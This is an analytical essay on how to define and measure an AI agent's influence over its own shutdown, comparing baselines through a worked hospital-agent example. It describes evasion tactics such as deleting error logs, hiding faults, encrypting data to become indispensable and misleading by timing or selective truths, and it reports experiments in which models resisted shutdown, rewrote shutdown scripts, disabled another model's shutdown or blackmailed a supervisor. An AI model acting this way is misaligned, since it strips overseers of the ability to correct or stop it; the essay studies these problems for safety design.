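### What is in the "off" world?

Joe Collman, who had commented on Turner's draft, objected that the world with the AI off may be a bad standard. Turner himself gave an extreme example, in which people leave one AI off and switch on a second one that destroys the world. The first AI passes the test even if it would also have destroyed the world.

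Turner answered that "off" should be interpreted reasonably, as what people would achieve by their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month. He also suggested comparing an AI with an earlier time, such as the early twenty-first century, instead of with a world that lacks only that AI. Suppose companies switch on a long series of AIs that steer people towards clicking on advertisements, and each leaves people slightly less able to pursue anything else. A weak but well-meaning AI that arrives afterwards passes a comparison with its own absence, since things are bad either way, even though people have lost a great deal compared with the world before the advertising AIs.

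Collman replied that "this system is off" is at least a simple condition, whereas "no powerful optimiser ever exists" is not, because humans with improved biology and closer connections to one another might eventually count as a powerful optimiser. He thought that if a designer wants an AI to do better than some moderate standard, it would be clearer to state that standard directly.

Collman's main objection concerned a default that favours a narrow set of goals. People with powerful technology might mistakenly pursue the wrong thing, such as, in his joke example, a utopia for enthusiasts of 1980s hairstyles. If they were heading there anyway, the world with the AI off scores very highly for that goal, and a non-obstructive AI has to match that score. It could not warn people of their mistake if the warning would make that utopia less likely, and it might even have to make the outcome irreversible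 before they noticed. Turner doubted that the default would be so lopsided and repeated that he did not mean non-obstruction as a constraint for an AI to follow. Collman thought people's mistakes would vary from goal to goal, so he saw no reason to expect an even default.

The objection applies to any rule that forbids every loss. Such a rule ranks a policy that improves one goal by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged above one that worsens one goal by 1 and improves all the others by 10. Collman considered comparing the AI with people who know everything it knows, but later doubted that this would help. He and Turner agreed that allowing a small loss would deal with the likely cases. For example, Collman suggested that people must keep at least 98% of what they could achieve for each goal with the AI off. If every goal starts at 100, a loss of 1 leaves 99% and is acceptable. He had no general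 method for setting the margin.

A 2% margin can allow an agent to remove its off-switch. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of ruining everything, and an off-switch would let people prevent it. Removing the switch lowers what people can expect to achieve by about 1%, which is within the margin. Losses also accumulate if each new agent's baseline includes the effects of earlier agents. At 2% each, 35 agents could halve what people are able to achieve.

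### Agents that people depend on

Once an agent has run for years, a world without it could mean one where nobody ever switched it on or one where somebody switches it off today. Suppose the hospital has used its agent for five years, and its staff's ability to manage patient records scores 130 with the agent running. The score would be 100 if the hospital had never had the agent, but 40 if the agent stopped today, because the old database is gone and nobody remembers the manual procedures.

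If the baseline is stopping the agent today, the agent could let its score decline from 130 to 50 and still count as non-obstructive. It would fail as soon as the score fell below 100 if the baseline were a world that never had it. The first baseline also gets easier to beat as staff forget more of their skills, which gives the agent a reason to discourage them from practising.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models this kind of dependence and predicts that human skills recover asymmetrically after people lose access to an AI, so switching it off does not simply reverse the effects of switching it on. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses the earlier comparison for people who take advice from an AI. It measures their loss of power as the gap between what they could attain at the start and what they actually attain. But the longer the agent runs, the harder it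 is to know what the hospital would have done without it. After five years, the hospital would probably have bought another system.

Dependence on an agent can also make people less willing to stop it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists cases in which people recognise that an AI should go offline but are unwilling to act because their organisation relies on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise distinguishes being technically able to stop a system from having a workable alternative to it. In such cases, a stop becomes less likely even though nobody has tampered with the off-switch or misled the overseers.

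### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt give a formal version of non-obstruction for a single shutdown decision. Their example is a chatbot that tries to keep a person talking. It first shapes the conversation, which may affect whether the person asks it to stop. If the person does ask, the chatbot either stops or finds a way to continue, such as opening a new chat window. The baseline is a world in which the chatbot shuts down at that point, so it includes whatever the chatbot has already done to the person.

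Let *U* be how well things go for the person and *U*(off) how well they would go if the agent shut down. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- **Obedience:** If the person asked for shutdown, for whatever reason, the agent and any agents it had created would certainly shut down.
- **Vigilance:** The person asks for shutdown whenever the information they have implies that the expected value of *U* is below that of *U*(off). They may also ask when they don't need to.
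- **Caution:** The expected value of *U*(off) is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it obeys, ensures vigilance and is cautious. Carey and Everitt prove that such an agent leaves the person no worse off than the neutral level. An agent that meets the first two conditions shuts down whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, so on average the person does at least as well as under shutdown. Caution guarantees that shutdown leaves the person at or above the neutral level.

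Carey and Everitt's main theorem links the first two conditions to Turner's idea. A policy satisfies obedience and vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change in the person's values and behaviour that preserves vigilance. The restriction is needed because a person who comes to dislike the chatbot might not start watching it more closely. To prove that non-obstruction requires both conditions, they take any lapse, however rare, and construct a person for whom it is harmful enough to outweigh everything else, so the conditions must hold with probability one.

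The theorem rules out some agents that reach the right outcome by the wrong means. One agent in the paper manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what they ask, and so shuts down exactly when their real preferences call for it. It still obstructs anyone who wants it to obey. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a weaker definition, which counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a while or improperly influence the decision, and that shutdown instructability rules out both.

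Vigilance depends on the information the person has, so an agent can hide faults from a person who still counts as vigilant. Suppose a night of the hospital agent's work is worth 10 without a serious fault and −50 with one, serious faults occur one night in ten, and stopping the agent is worth 0. If the agent hides every fault, the reviewer cannot tell good nights from bad ones, and letting it run is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. A reviewer who never stops it therefore counts as vigilant. If the logs showed every fault, the reviewer would stop the agent on the bad nights and the average would be 9. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by deceiving people or withholding information, but under their definition it can when the hidden faults are rare or mild enough.

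### The indispensability loophole

An agent can satisfy obedience and vigilance and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the hospital agent encrypts the new database so that nobody can read it unless the agent is running. Its work is poor, worth −20, but stopping it would cut doctors off from every record, which is worth −100, so a vigilant reviewer has no reason to stop it. The agent would obey if they did, and it counts as non-obstructive because even its poor work is better than shutdown.

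Caution closes this loophole because stopping the agent would leave the hospital at −100, which is below zero, so the encryption violates the condition even if nobody ever wants to stop the agent. But caution is an average, so it can miss dangers that arise only occasionally. If stopping the agent is worth 10 on nine nights and −90 on the tenth, the average is zero and the agent passes, even though people may most need to stop it on the tenth night.

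Caution also requires choosing a baseline, because someone has to decide what level of utility counts as zero. Carey and Everitt note that a designer can shift any measure of utility so that zero is the required level. If the hospital sets zero at how it would have fared without the agent, caution uses an agent-absent baseline for the consequences of shutdown. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a different baseline for a related problem. It measures how much influence a bystander loses to someone else's AI assistant by comparing that assistant with another assistant rather than with no assistant.

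If zero is set at 100, the hospital's score without the agent, caution also rules out dependence that nobody intended. If the agent is shut down after five years of honest work, the staff score only 40, so the agent fails. To pass, it would have to help keep a replacement ready. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, human expertise and tested procedures for the transition. *The enrichment paradox* proposes regular practice without AI. In its model, when the AI capability parameter is 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more human capability than the model's baseline. Carey and Everitt likewise want shutdown to include a responsible return of control, since abruptly switching off a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous.

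Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises the agent's task reward subject to all three conditions. Applying it directly requires a description of what the person values, because vigilance and caution both depend on *U*. Designers who had such a description could tell the agent to pursue those values, and would have much less need for a shutdown instruction. As a partial substitute for caution, they suggest AUP and Krakovna's bonus for keeping future tasks achievable, which favour small or reversible effects without requiring a full description of the person's values.

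## What does a reference policy bring with it?

A reference policy puts another agent, or a person, in the same job. The baseline is then the chance that overseers would have shut down that stand-in. Because the stand-in sends reports and can be shut down, it is easier to compare with a working agent than an absent agent would be.

In their work on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues mention that inaction can mean following a baseline policy, though they chose a policy of constant no-ops. Others have suggested baseline policies that do some work.

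### Who stands in for the agent?

A designer could write down a norm for the task, like Krakovna's rule that an idle car should follow the road. The hospital's norm might be to copy records in order, file a report each evening and leave the monitoring system alone. Lindner and colleagues consider building such a policy from expert knowledge, but warn that this is time-consuming and not always feasible. They regard safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving, as an open problem. A short norm also gives little guidance on rare events, such as the discovery of a serious fault.

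In a reply to a reader of Krakovna's 2020 post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" reference policy that would replace the no-op at each step and encode what should normally happen. AUP would then amount to improving on that policy. Because the reference policy would start from whatever state the agent has reached, this baseline would include an alert filter that the agent installed yesterday, just as the stepwise inaction baseline did.

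Shah answered the sleeping-driver problem by comparing what an agent does with what people expected it to do. For everyday harms, this gives the same result as a stepwise inaction baseline. Nobody expects a stranger to steal their wallet, so a theft counts as an impact under both baselines. The comparison also works in the hospital example if the reviewer expects ordinary work and the usual report. The baseline is then ordinary work, so a one-sided constraint permits the work and forbids deleting the error log.

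However, people base their expectations on what they have seen. An agent that leaves small faults out of its reports for a year teaches the reviewer to expect such reports, and the omissions then count as having no influence. "Expect" can also mean "demand", as when a manager expects honesty from an employee they predict will lie. If the designer uses that meaning, the baseline is a norm again, and someone has to write it.

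The last two candidates are a previous version of the agent and an imitation of the human worker who used to do the job. A previous version is convenient because the hospital can still run it and has records of how often reviewers stopped it. An imitation is attractive because the staff already trusted that worker.

### Competence that looks like interference

On the night of the fault, the new agent's ordinary work has an influence of −15 points when measured against last year's cruder agent, which the reviewer would stop 25% of the time. If the reviewer stopped the old agent more often because it garbled more records and made more obvious mistakes, then the new agent has lowered the chance of a stop by doing a better job.

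A one-sided constraint forbids that improvement. To keep working under it, the new agent would have to garble enough records to raise the chance of a stop back to 25%. Being more reliable makes the agent look worse on this measure. If it worked so well that the reviewer stopped it only 2% of the time, its influence would be −23 points, the same as for deleting the log.

A partial remedy is to replace only some of the agent's conduct. The new agent does the migration, and the designer asks how often the reviewer would stop it if last year's agent had kept the logs and written the report. If the answer is 12%, ordinary work has an influence of −2 points and deleting the log has −10, so a small tolerance would allow the work but not the deletion. But this requires a clear line between doing the work and reporting it, and an agent could blur that line by choosing work methods that hide faults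 because they leave few traces in the logs.

A reference that overseers trust causes the opposite problem. The table compares four invented references on the night of the fault, with influence in percentage points.

| Reference policy | Chance of a stop | Influence of ordinary work | Influence of deleting the log | What a one-sided constraint permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's agent, which makes visible mistakes | 25% | −15 | −23 | Neither |
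| An agent that writes soothing reports | 5% | +5 | −3 | Ordinary work |
| An agent that deletes awkward logs | 2% | +8 | 0 | Both |
| An experienced clerk whom the reviewer trusts | 1% | +9 | +1 | Both |

A higher baseline makes the constraint stricter. Visible mistakes by the reference policy raise the baseline, while persuasion, tampering and well-earned trust all lower it. Using the soothing agent as the reference seems to give the right result, but it also lets the new agent write equally soothing reports as long as the chance of a stop stays at 5% or more. With the clerk as the reference, the constraint permits the new agent to delete the log, because the reviewer would hardly ever stop the clerk and the calculation ignores the clerk's honesty.

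### Quantilizers

A designer could instead require the agent to *act* much as the reference would, which avoids having to predict the reviewer's decision. If the agent is stopped less often because it does better work than the reference, it also incurs no penalty, provided the reference would sometimes work that way too.

One formal version is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a distribution over actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution, such as the best tenth when *q* is 0.1.

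Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states the key property as *Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q*, where *D(a)* is the probability that the reference takes action *a* and *Q(a)* is the probability that the quantilizer does. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer is at most ten times as likely as the reference to take any given action, and its expected harm is at most ten times as high.

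If the reference deletes the error log on one night in 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer deletes it on at most one night in 100. It may well reach that limit, because deleting the log keeps the migration running and so ranks high for task reward. At that limit, the chance of at least one deletion over 100 nights would rise from about 10% to 63%. A plan that needs one unusual action on each of three nights could become 1,000 (10³) times as likely. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

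Carey examines when the guarantee holds by dividing an agent's performance into the reward the designer wrote down and everything left out of it. If the omitted part can only lower performance, and lowers the reference's by at most *k* on average, it lowers the quantilizer's by at most *k/q*. Deleting the log fits this case, because the task reward doesn't include the harm. If the omitted part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

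Carey then gave agents misleading rewards in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers outperformed the maximisers in all three tasks. But they clearly outperformed plain imitation only with the hopping robot, with *q* at 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those was a pinball game, the only task covered by the theoretical guarantee.

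*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. The pick is probably safe, whereas a hard search for the "best" apple might find the rotten one. The paper also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, which is the main question for a shutdown baseline too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives another reason for doubt, as it expects that making agents optimise less strongly would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

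### KL penalties and imitated workers

Developers of language models already use a method for keeping a trained model close to a reference, called the base policy. They subtract a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) defines for two distributions *P* and *Q* as:

*KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))*

The penalty is large if the trained model often does things that the base policy would rarely do. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that best balances the reward *R* against a KL penalty of weight β:

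*π\*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)*

The result is the base policy π₀ with each response *y* made more or less likely according to its reward. Suppose the base policy deletes the log on 1% of fault nights, and deletion earns 3β more reward than leaving the log alone. This difference multiplies the odds of deletion by e³, or about 20, which raises its probability from 1% to 17%. If the base policy would never delete the log, the probability stays at zero. *Catastrophic Goodhart* argues that a KL penalty also fails to protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, in which extreme overestimates are too common to ignore.

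An imitation can almost never rule an action out completely. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an agent that stays close to an imitation of trusted people. Their argument has four steps:

1. In a new situation, a careful imitator cannot be sure what the people would do, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take.
2. An agent seeking reward can exploit those actions.
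3. Policies that come close to the maximum reward are simple to describe.
4. A careful imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

They prove a version of this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable hypothesis. After an event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward while keeping a small KL divergence from the imitator. The bound on that divergence depends mainly on how complicated the event and the reward are to describe. More training data hardly helps, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

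For the hospital, the first serious fault could be such an event. Suppose the clerk would always report it, and the reviewer would then stop the work 80% of the time. An imitation trained on uneventful nights might report the fault with probability 80% and delete the log with probability 20%. The baseline chance of a stop would then fall from 80% to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 2% = 64.4%, so a one-sided constraint would let the agent delete the log one time in five. A KL limit could let the agent delete the log every time, which would take a divergence of log(1/0.2) ≈ 1.6 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

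Cohen and colleagues tested limits of 10 and 20 nats on the language model Mixtral, which played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. After the first few silences, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the limit.

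With 10 nats, the teacher went silent less reliably, but still much more often than real teachers would. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour with odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations looks like this. Another language model judged the original Mixtral the better teacher in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat version and 89% with the 20-nat version. The trained teachers were unhelpful but not dangerous, and the experiment did not test whether the policies that earn the most reward are simple.

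Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It takes several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one plausible model of the clerk never deletes logs, the imitator gives deletion a probability of zero, and no finite KL limit permits it. When the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, an agent that stays close to this imitator is at least as close to the real person. But nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, so they could not test it. The hospital would also need someone on hand to answer the agent's questions.

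### Drift between versions

A previous version becomes out of date, so a hospital might use each outgoing agent as the reference for its replacement. Small reductions can then add up, as they did when each step had its own tolerance. With a tolerance of 3 percentage points, eight replacements could lower the chance that the agent is stopped from 25% to 1%, even though every version passed the test. Some of the fall may come from better work and the rest from more persuasive reports, but the test does not distinguish between the two.

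Without a tolerance, the chance of a stop can never fall from one version to the next. If one version happens to be clumsy and gets stopped often, every later version must be stopped at least as often.

Limiting the KL divergence between versions does not solve this. According to *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several standard training methods limit how far each new policy diverges from the previous one, but they do so to keep training stable. Cohen and colleagues show that two policies can each have a small divergence from a third while one has a large divergence from the other. Suppose a clerk never deletes logs, an imitation of the clerk deletes them on one night in 1,000, and an agent copies the imitation exactly. The divergence of the clerk from the imitation is about 0.001, and the divergence of the agent from the imitation is zero. But the divergence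 of the agent from the clerk is infinite, because the agent sometimes deletes logs and the clerk never does.

Differences in the chance of a stop are easier to bound, because the total change cannot exceed the sum of the changes at each step. A designer could therefore keep the first version as a second, permanent reference and also limit the total change from it. That limit would eventually prevent further improvement, just as the initial inaction baseline limited how much trust the agent could earn.

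### Shutdown resistance in language models

If the reference is a language model, its habits towards shutdown affect the baseline, because it may influence whether overseers order a stop and may not obey the order. Suppose the reviewer orders a stop on 80% of nights and the reference ignores a quarter of the orders. The reference then shuts down on 60% of nights, so a one-sided constraint allows the agent to ignore a quarter of the orders it receives too. A designer can prevent this by counting orders instead of completed shutdowns and making obedience a separate requirement, as Thornley does.

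Several experiments have measured how often models resist shutdown. In a study Thorstad describes, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

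An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when the instruction said to comply even if the task was unfinished, but only 2% of the time when it gave shutdown priority over any other instruction. Thorstad objects that this was a single study of one harmless task, and that most of the resistance that remained after instructions came from one model.

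Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They used a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if it triggered the shutdown in its very next action. Each figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from 1,000 runs:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to comply | 84% |
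| Told that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

With the two clearest sets of instructions, o3 and o4-mini never resisted shutdown in 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a survival drive. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the models had worked out that shutdown would stop them from reaching their goal, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed this reasoning. The commenter expected the reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks.

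However that dispute is settled, using such a model as the reference is a problem because its habits depend on its instructions, so the reference has to include them. The hospital could make the same model look almost always defiant or perfectly obedient by changing a few lines of those instructions. Unfinished work was also enough to cause resistance, and the records migration will be unfinished at every evening shutdown except the last.

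Newer models resist less in some tests, but their behaviour still varies with the conditions. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests with their signature check available. The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% in replayed sessions with real developers. In the replayed sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed the request.

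The next table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most non-compliance. The last column shows how often models wrongly stopped when the researchers hid a shutdown request in the data the models were reading and no signature check was available.

| Model | Ignored genuine request, with check | Ignored genuine request, without check | Stopped for hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
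| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A gullible reference policy also distorts the baseline. A reference based on Gemini 3.1 Pro would often shut down for a forged request. If the designer counts every shutdown, an agent that rightly ignores the forgery appears to have greatly reduced its chance of shutdown. Counting only orders from overseers avoids this problem too.

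DeepSeek V4 Pro did much worse in another test. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the model rewrote its shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without added guardrails. The finding came from Concordia AI, a Beijing company that DeepSeek paid to audit the model, and it was based on scripted tests, not live use. A designer using this model as a reference could choose a rate from 1.7%, its result in the replayed developer sessions, to 40%.

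None of these rates measures whether a model influences the decision to stop it. Such influence would affect the baseline even if the designer counts only orders. *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes what one OpenAI model did before a planned shutdown. The model, an internal research assistant, read in a chat that a system update would shut it down. It considered setting up an outside job to restart itself, but dropped the idea. It then saved handover notes, warned the researchers about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new environment. An OpenAI safety researcher did not consider this misaligned, but said that such preparation could make other incidents more serious. If this model were the hospital's reference, its openness and its effort to keep running would both become part of the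 baseline.

An imitation of a human worker might also have such habits. Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to prevent the shutdown of other models. Fortune (2026) reported one case in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another model it had a good history with. One possible explanation, according to a later Fortune article (2026), is that the models learned from human data how people protect one another. If a clerk covers for colleagues, a faithful imitation of that clerk would too, and the constraint would then allow the agent to do the same.

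## Does telling overseers the truth count as interference?

With ordinary work as the baseline, the hospital agent's truthful report of the fault has an influence of +70 percentage points, while deleting the error log has an influence of −8. A two-sided constraint with a tolerance of 10 points therefore forbids the report and permits the deletion.

A simple model explains the gap. Suppose the reviewer stops the agent 80% of the time after learning about the fault and 2% of the time otherwise. If the agent files its usual report, the reviewer finds the fault in the log about one night in ten, which gives the 10% chance of a stop. Deleting the log lowers the reviewer's chance of learning about the fault from about 10% to zero, while reporting the fault raises it to 100%. The influence of each action is the change in the reviewer's chance of learning about the fault multiplied by 78 points,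 the difference between 80% and 2%.

When an agent usually reveals little, its overseers know less, so a truthful report changes the chance of a stop more. A two-sided constraint on that chance therefore restricts honesty most where overseers are worst informed.

A designer could keep counting honest reports like any other influence, count only influence that makes a shutdown less likely, exempt true statements, or change the baseline to what an informed reviewer would decide.

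### Counting every effect

Thornley bans causing the shutdown button press as well as preventing it, and true statements can cause it. An agent that preferred to be off could send the reviewer every real but harmless formatting error it found until the reviewer gave up and pressed the button.

Under Thornley's wording, an honest agent might still not count as interfering, because one that reports a fault as part of its job is not *trying* to get itself stopped. This distinction is lost when we measure shutdown influence, which ignores intentions. An agent could also offset the effect of disclosing a fault by describing it on page 40 of an appendix that the reviewer never reads, so that the disclosure has no influence on its chance of shutdown.

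The AI safety researcher Max Harms met a similar difficulty when he tried to write a formula for corrigibility. He wanted an agent that gives a person more power without changing what that person values:

*corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))*

Here π is the agent's policy, π₀ is a null policy of doing nothing, and *V* stands for the person's values. Empowerment is how much more the person's actions bring about what they value under π than under π₀. In one of Harms's examples, servants read a queen's body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. She has no power over her diet, because her orders make no difference.

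The *sim* term compares how likely each possible set of values is under the two policies. It is 1 if the agent has no effect on the person's values and falls towards 0 as the effect grows. Harms suggests exp(−KL) as one version, where KL is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

Suppose a reviewer is equally likely to put speed or caution first if the agent does nothing. The agent tells the reviewer about past failures of medical software, and the chance that the reviewer puts caution first rises to 80%. The divergence is 0.19, so *sim* falls from 1 to 0.82. If the agent produced the same change by lying, *sim* would fall by the same amount.

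Harms himself raises the objection that his measure discourages an AI from helping people revise their values in ways they would endorse, even just by discussing the history of philosophy with them. A reader added that the measure stops the AI from defending people against manipulation by others. Harms agreed, and thought the AI might even manipulate people on behalf of outsiders who would have influenced them if the AI had done nothing.

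Over a long period, the null policy has the same problem as an absent agent, because people would replace an AI that did nothing. If the replacement would have changed their values, the real AI has an incentive to change them in the same way. Harms instead suggests comparing the agent's conduct with a brief freeze in the present. People's values would hardly change during the freeze, so the AI could protect them from outsiders. But the measure would still penalise a conversation that immediately changed someone's values. Harms is sure the formula is wrong and offers it as a starting point.

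Harms's formula measures values rather than decisions, so it would not penalise the hospital agent for a report that changes only the reviewer's beliefs. This is an advantage over shutdown influence, but many reports change the reviewer's values as well. A reviewer who learns that twenty patients nearly received the wrong dose may come to care more about caution.

### Counting only reductions

Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown and replaces the button with any kind of request. He applies the requirements only in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. He is concerned with agents whose actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, and a faulty migration would not lead to one.

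A one-sided constraint permits the truthful report but does not require it. With ordinary work as the baseline, the usual report has zero influence even though it omits the fault. The agent also has a reason to leave the fault out, because being stopped would end the migration and the task reward that comes with it.

The constraint also permits false alarms. The agent could invent a computer virus to get itself stopped, since that only raises the chance.

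The one-sided constraint also forbids some true statements. On another night the work is sound, but an automatic check wrongly reports 3,000 missing records. The agent knows that the check counted archived patients, whose records are not due to move until next week. The reviewer stops the agent 50% of the time if it files its usual report without mentioning this, and 10% of the time if it explains the mistake. The explanation has an influence of −40 points, so the constraint forbids it, and the reviewer decides based on an error.

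Any successful argument for staying on has this problem, however sound it is, because it succeeds by making a stop less likely.

### Exempting true statements

A designer could exempt true statements from the constraint. The agent could then report the fault and explain the false alarm, but could not delete the log or invent a virus. Nayebi's design also has a separate term for truthfulness.

The weakness of the exemption is that an agent can mislead people without making a false statement. In tonight's usual report, the agent might write that it copied 40,000 records and that all twelve automatic checks passed. Both statements would be true, but the fault is in the dosage units, which none of the checks covers.

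Timing gives the agent another way to mislead. If the reviewer decides at eight each evening whether to stop the agent, the agent could report each day's faults at nine. It would never lie or keep a fault secret overnight, but the reviewer would always decide without knowing about that day's faults.

The exemption also covers facts that nobody asked for. The agent should volunteer some of these, such as the fault, but others have nothing to do with whether the work is safe. The agent might mention that the reviewer's manager dislikes delays, or that the last person who stopped a migration lost a bonus. With a blanket exemption, it could search everything it knows for the facts most likely to keep it running.

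An exemption for true statements could cover blackmail. In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails, from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The affair was real within the fiction, and the threat may have been sincere.

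The designer could narrow the exemption to relevant facts that the agent discloses fully and in time. An obvious test of relevance is whether knowing a fact would change the overseers' decision. Applying that test requires working out what they would decide if they knew the fact.

### Comparing with an informed reviewer

An informed-overseer baseline is the chance that overseers would stop the agent if they knew the relevant facts the agent knows. On the night of the fault, that chance is 80%. The table gives influence in percentage points.

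| Conduct tonight | Chance of a stop | Against ordinary work (10%) | Against an informed reviewer (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work and report | 10% | 0 | −70 |
| Silence | 60% | +50 | −20 |
| Truthful report of the fault | 80% | +70 | 0 |
| Deleting the error log | 2% | −8 | −78 |

A one-sided constraint now permits only one of these four kinds of conduct, the truthful report. Leaving out the fault counts as greatly reducing the chance of a stop, almost as much as deleting the log does.

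This baseline also allows honest reassurance. On the night of the false alarm, an informed reviewer would stop the agent 10% of the time, so explaining the mistake has zero influence. If the agent exaggerated how well the work was going and lowered the chance of being stopped to 4%, its influence would be −6 percentage points. Earned trust is no longer a problem, as long as the reviewer trusts the agent no more than an informed reviewer would.

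However, an agent can lie and still match the informed reviewer's chance of stopping it. On the night of the fault, it could report a made-up virus alarming enough to make the reviewer stop it 80% of the time. Its measured influence would be zero, but the hospital would look for a virus and leave the fault in place.

The next table compares the four rules with no tolerance. The first three use ordinary work as the baseline, and the informed-reviewer rule is one-sided.

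| Conduct | Count all effects | Count only reductions | Count all effects except those of true statements | Informed reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the fault in time | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Leaves out the fault | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Reports the fault after the decision | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Deletes the error log | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
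| Explains a false alarm truthfully | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Invents a virus | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |

Only the informed-reviewer rule forbids leaving out the fault or reporting it too late. Combined with a separate ban on false statements, it gives the right answer in all six cases.

Collman proposed a similar comparison for non-obstruction because he worried that Turner's condition would give an AI a reason to hide information. In his example, people do not yet know whether they want P or Q. Their current plan is ideal for Q but works only 40% as well for P. The AI knows of a plan that works 99% as well for Q and much better for P. If it told them, they would probably switch, and they would lose 1% if they turned out to want Q. Strict non-obstruction allows no loss for any goal, so it forbids the AI from mentioning the better plan.

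Collman suggested comparing the AI with people who have all of its knowledge but have left it switched off. Those people would already know about the better plan, so telling real people about it would not count as obstruction.

### Overseers who lack the knowledge

Collman later doubted his proposal. Assuming that people know everything the AI knows is safe only if they do. Otherwise the AI expects too much of them and could take actions that work out well for informed people and arbitrarily badly for everyone else.

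A shutdown constraint could fail in the same way. Suppose the hospital agent sets up the new database so that a power cut would erase every prescription unless someone typed a particular recovery command. An informed reviewer would know the command and stop the agent only 5% of the time. The real reviewer knows about neither the danger nor the command, and also stops the agent 5% of the time. The agent's influence is therefore zero, even though nobody at the hospital could recover the prescriptions.

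To prevent this, the hypothetical reviewer would have to decide on behalf of the actual staff, knowing that none of them has the command. Such a reviewer might stop the agent 70% of the time, and hiding the danger would then have an influence of −65 points.

The comparison must also be based on what the real reviewer would do after the agent acts. If the agent models the reviewer as having access to the agent's own memory, the modelled reviewer knows about the fault whether or not the log exists. The predicted chance of a stop is then 80% either way, so deleting the log appears to have no influence.

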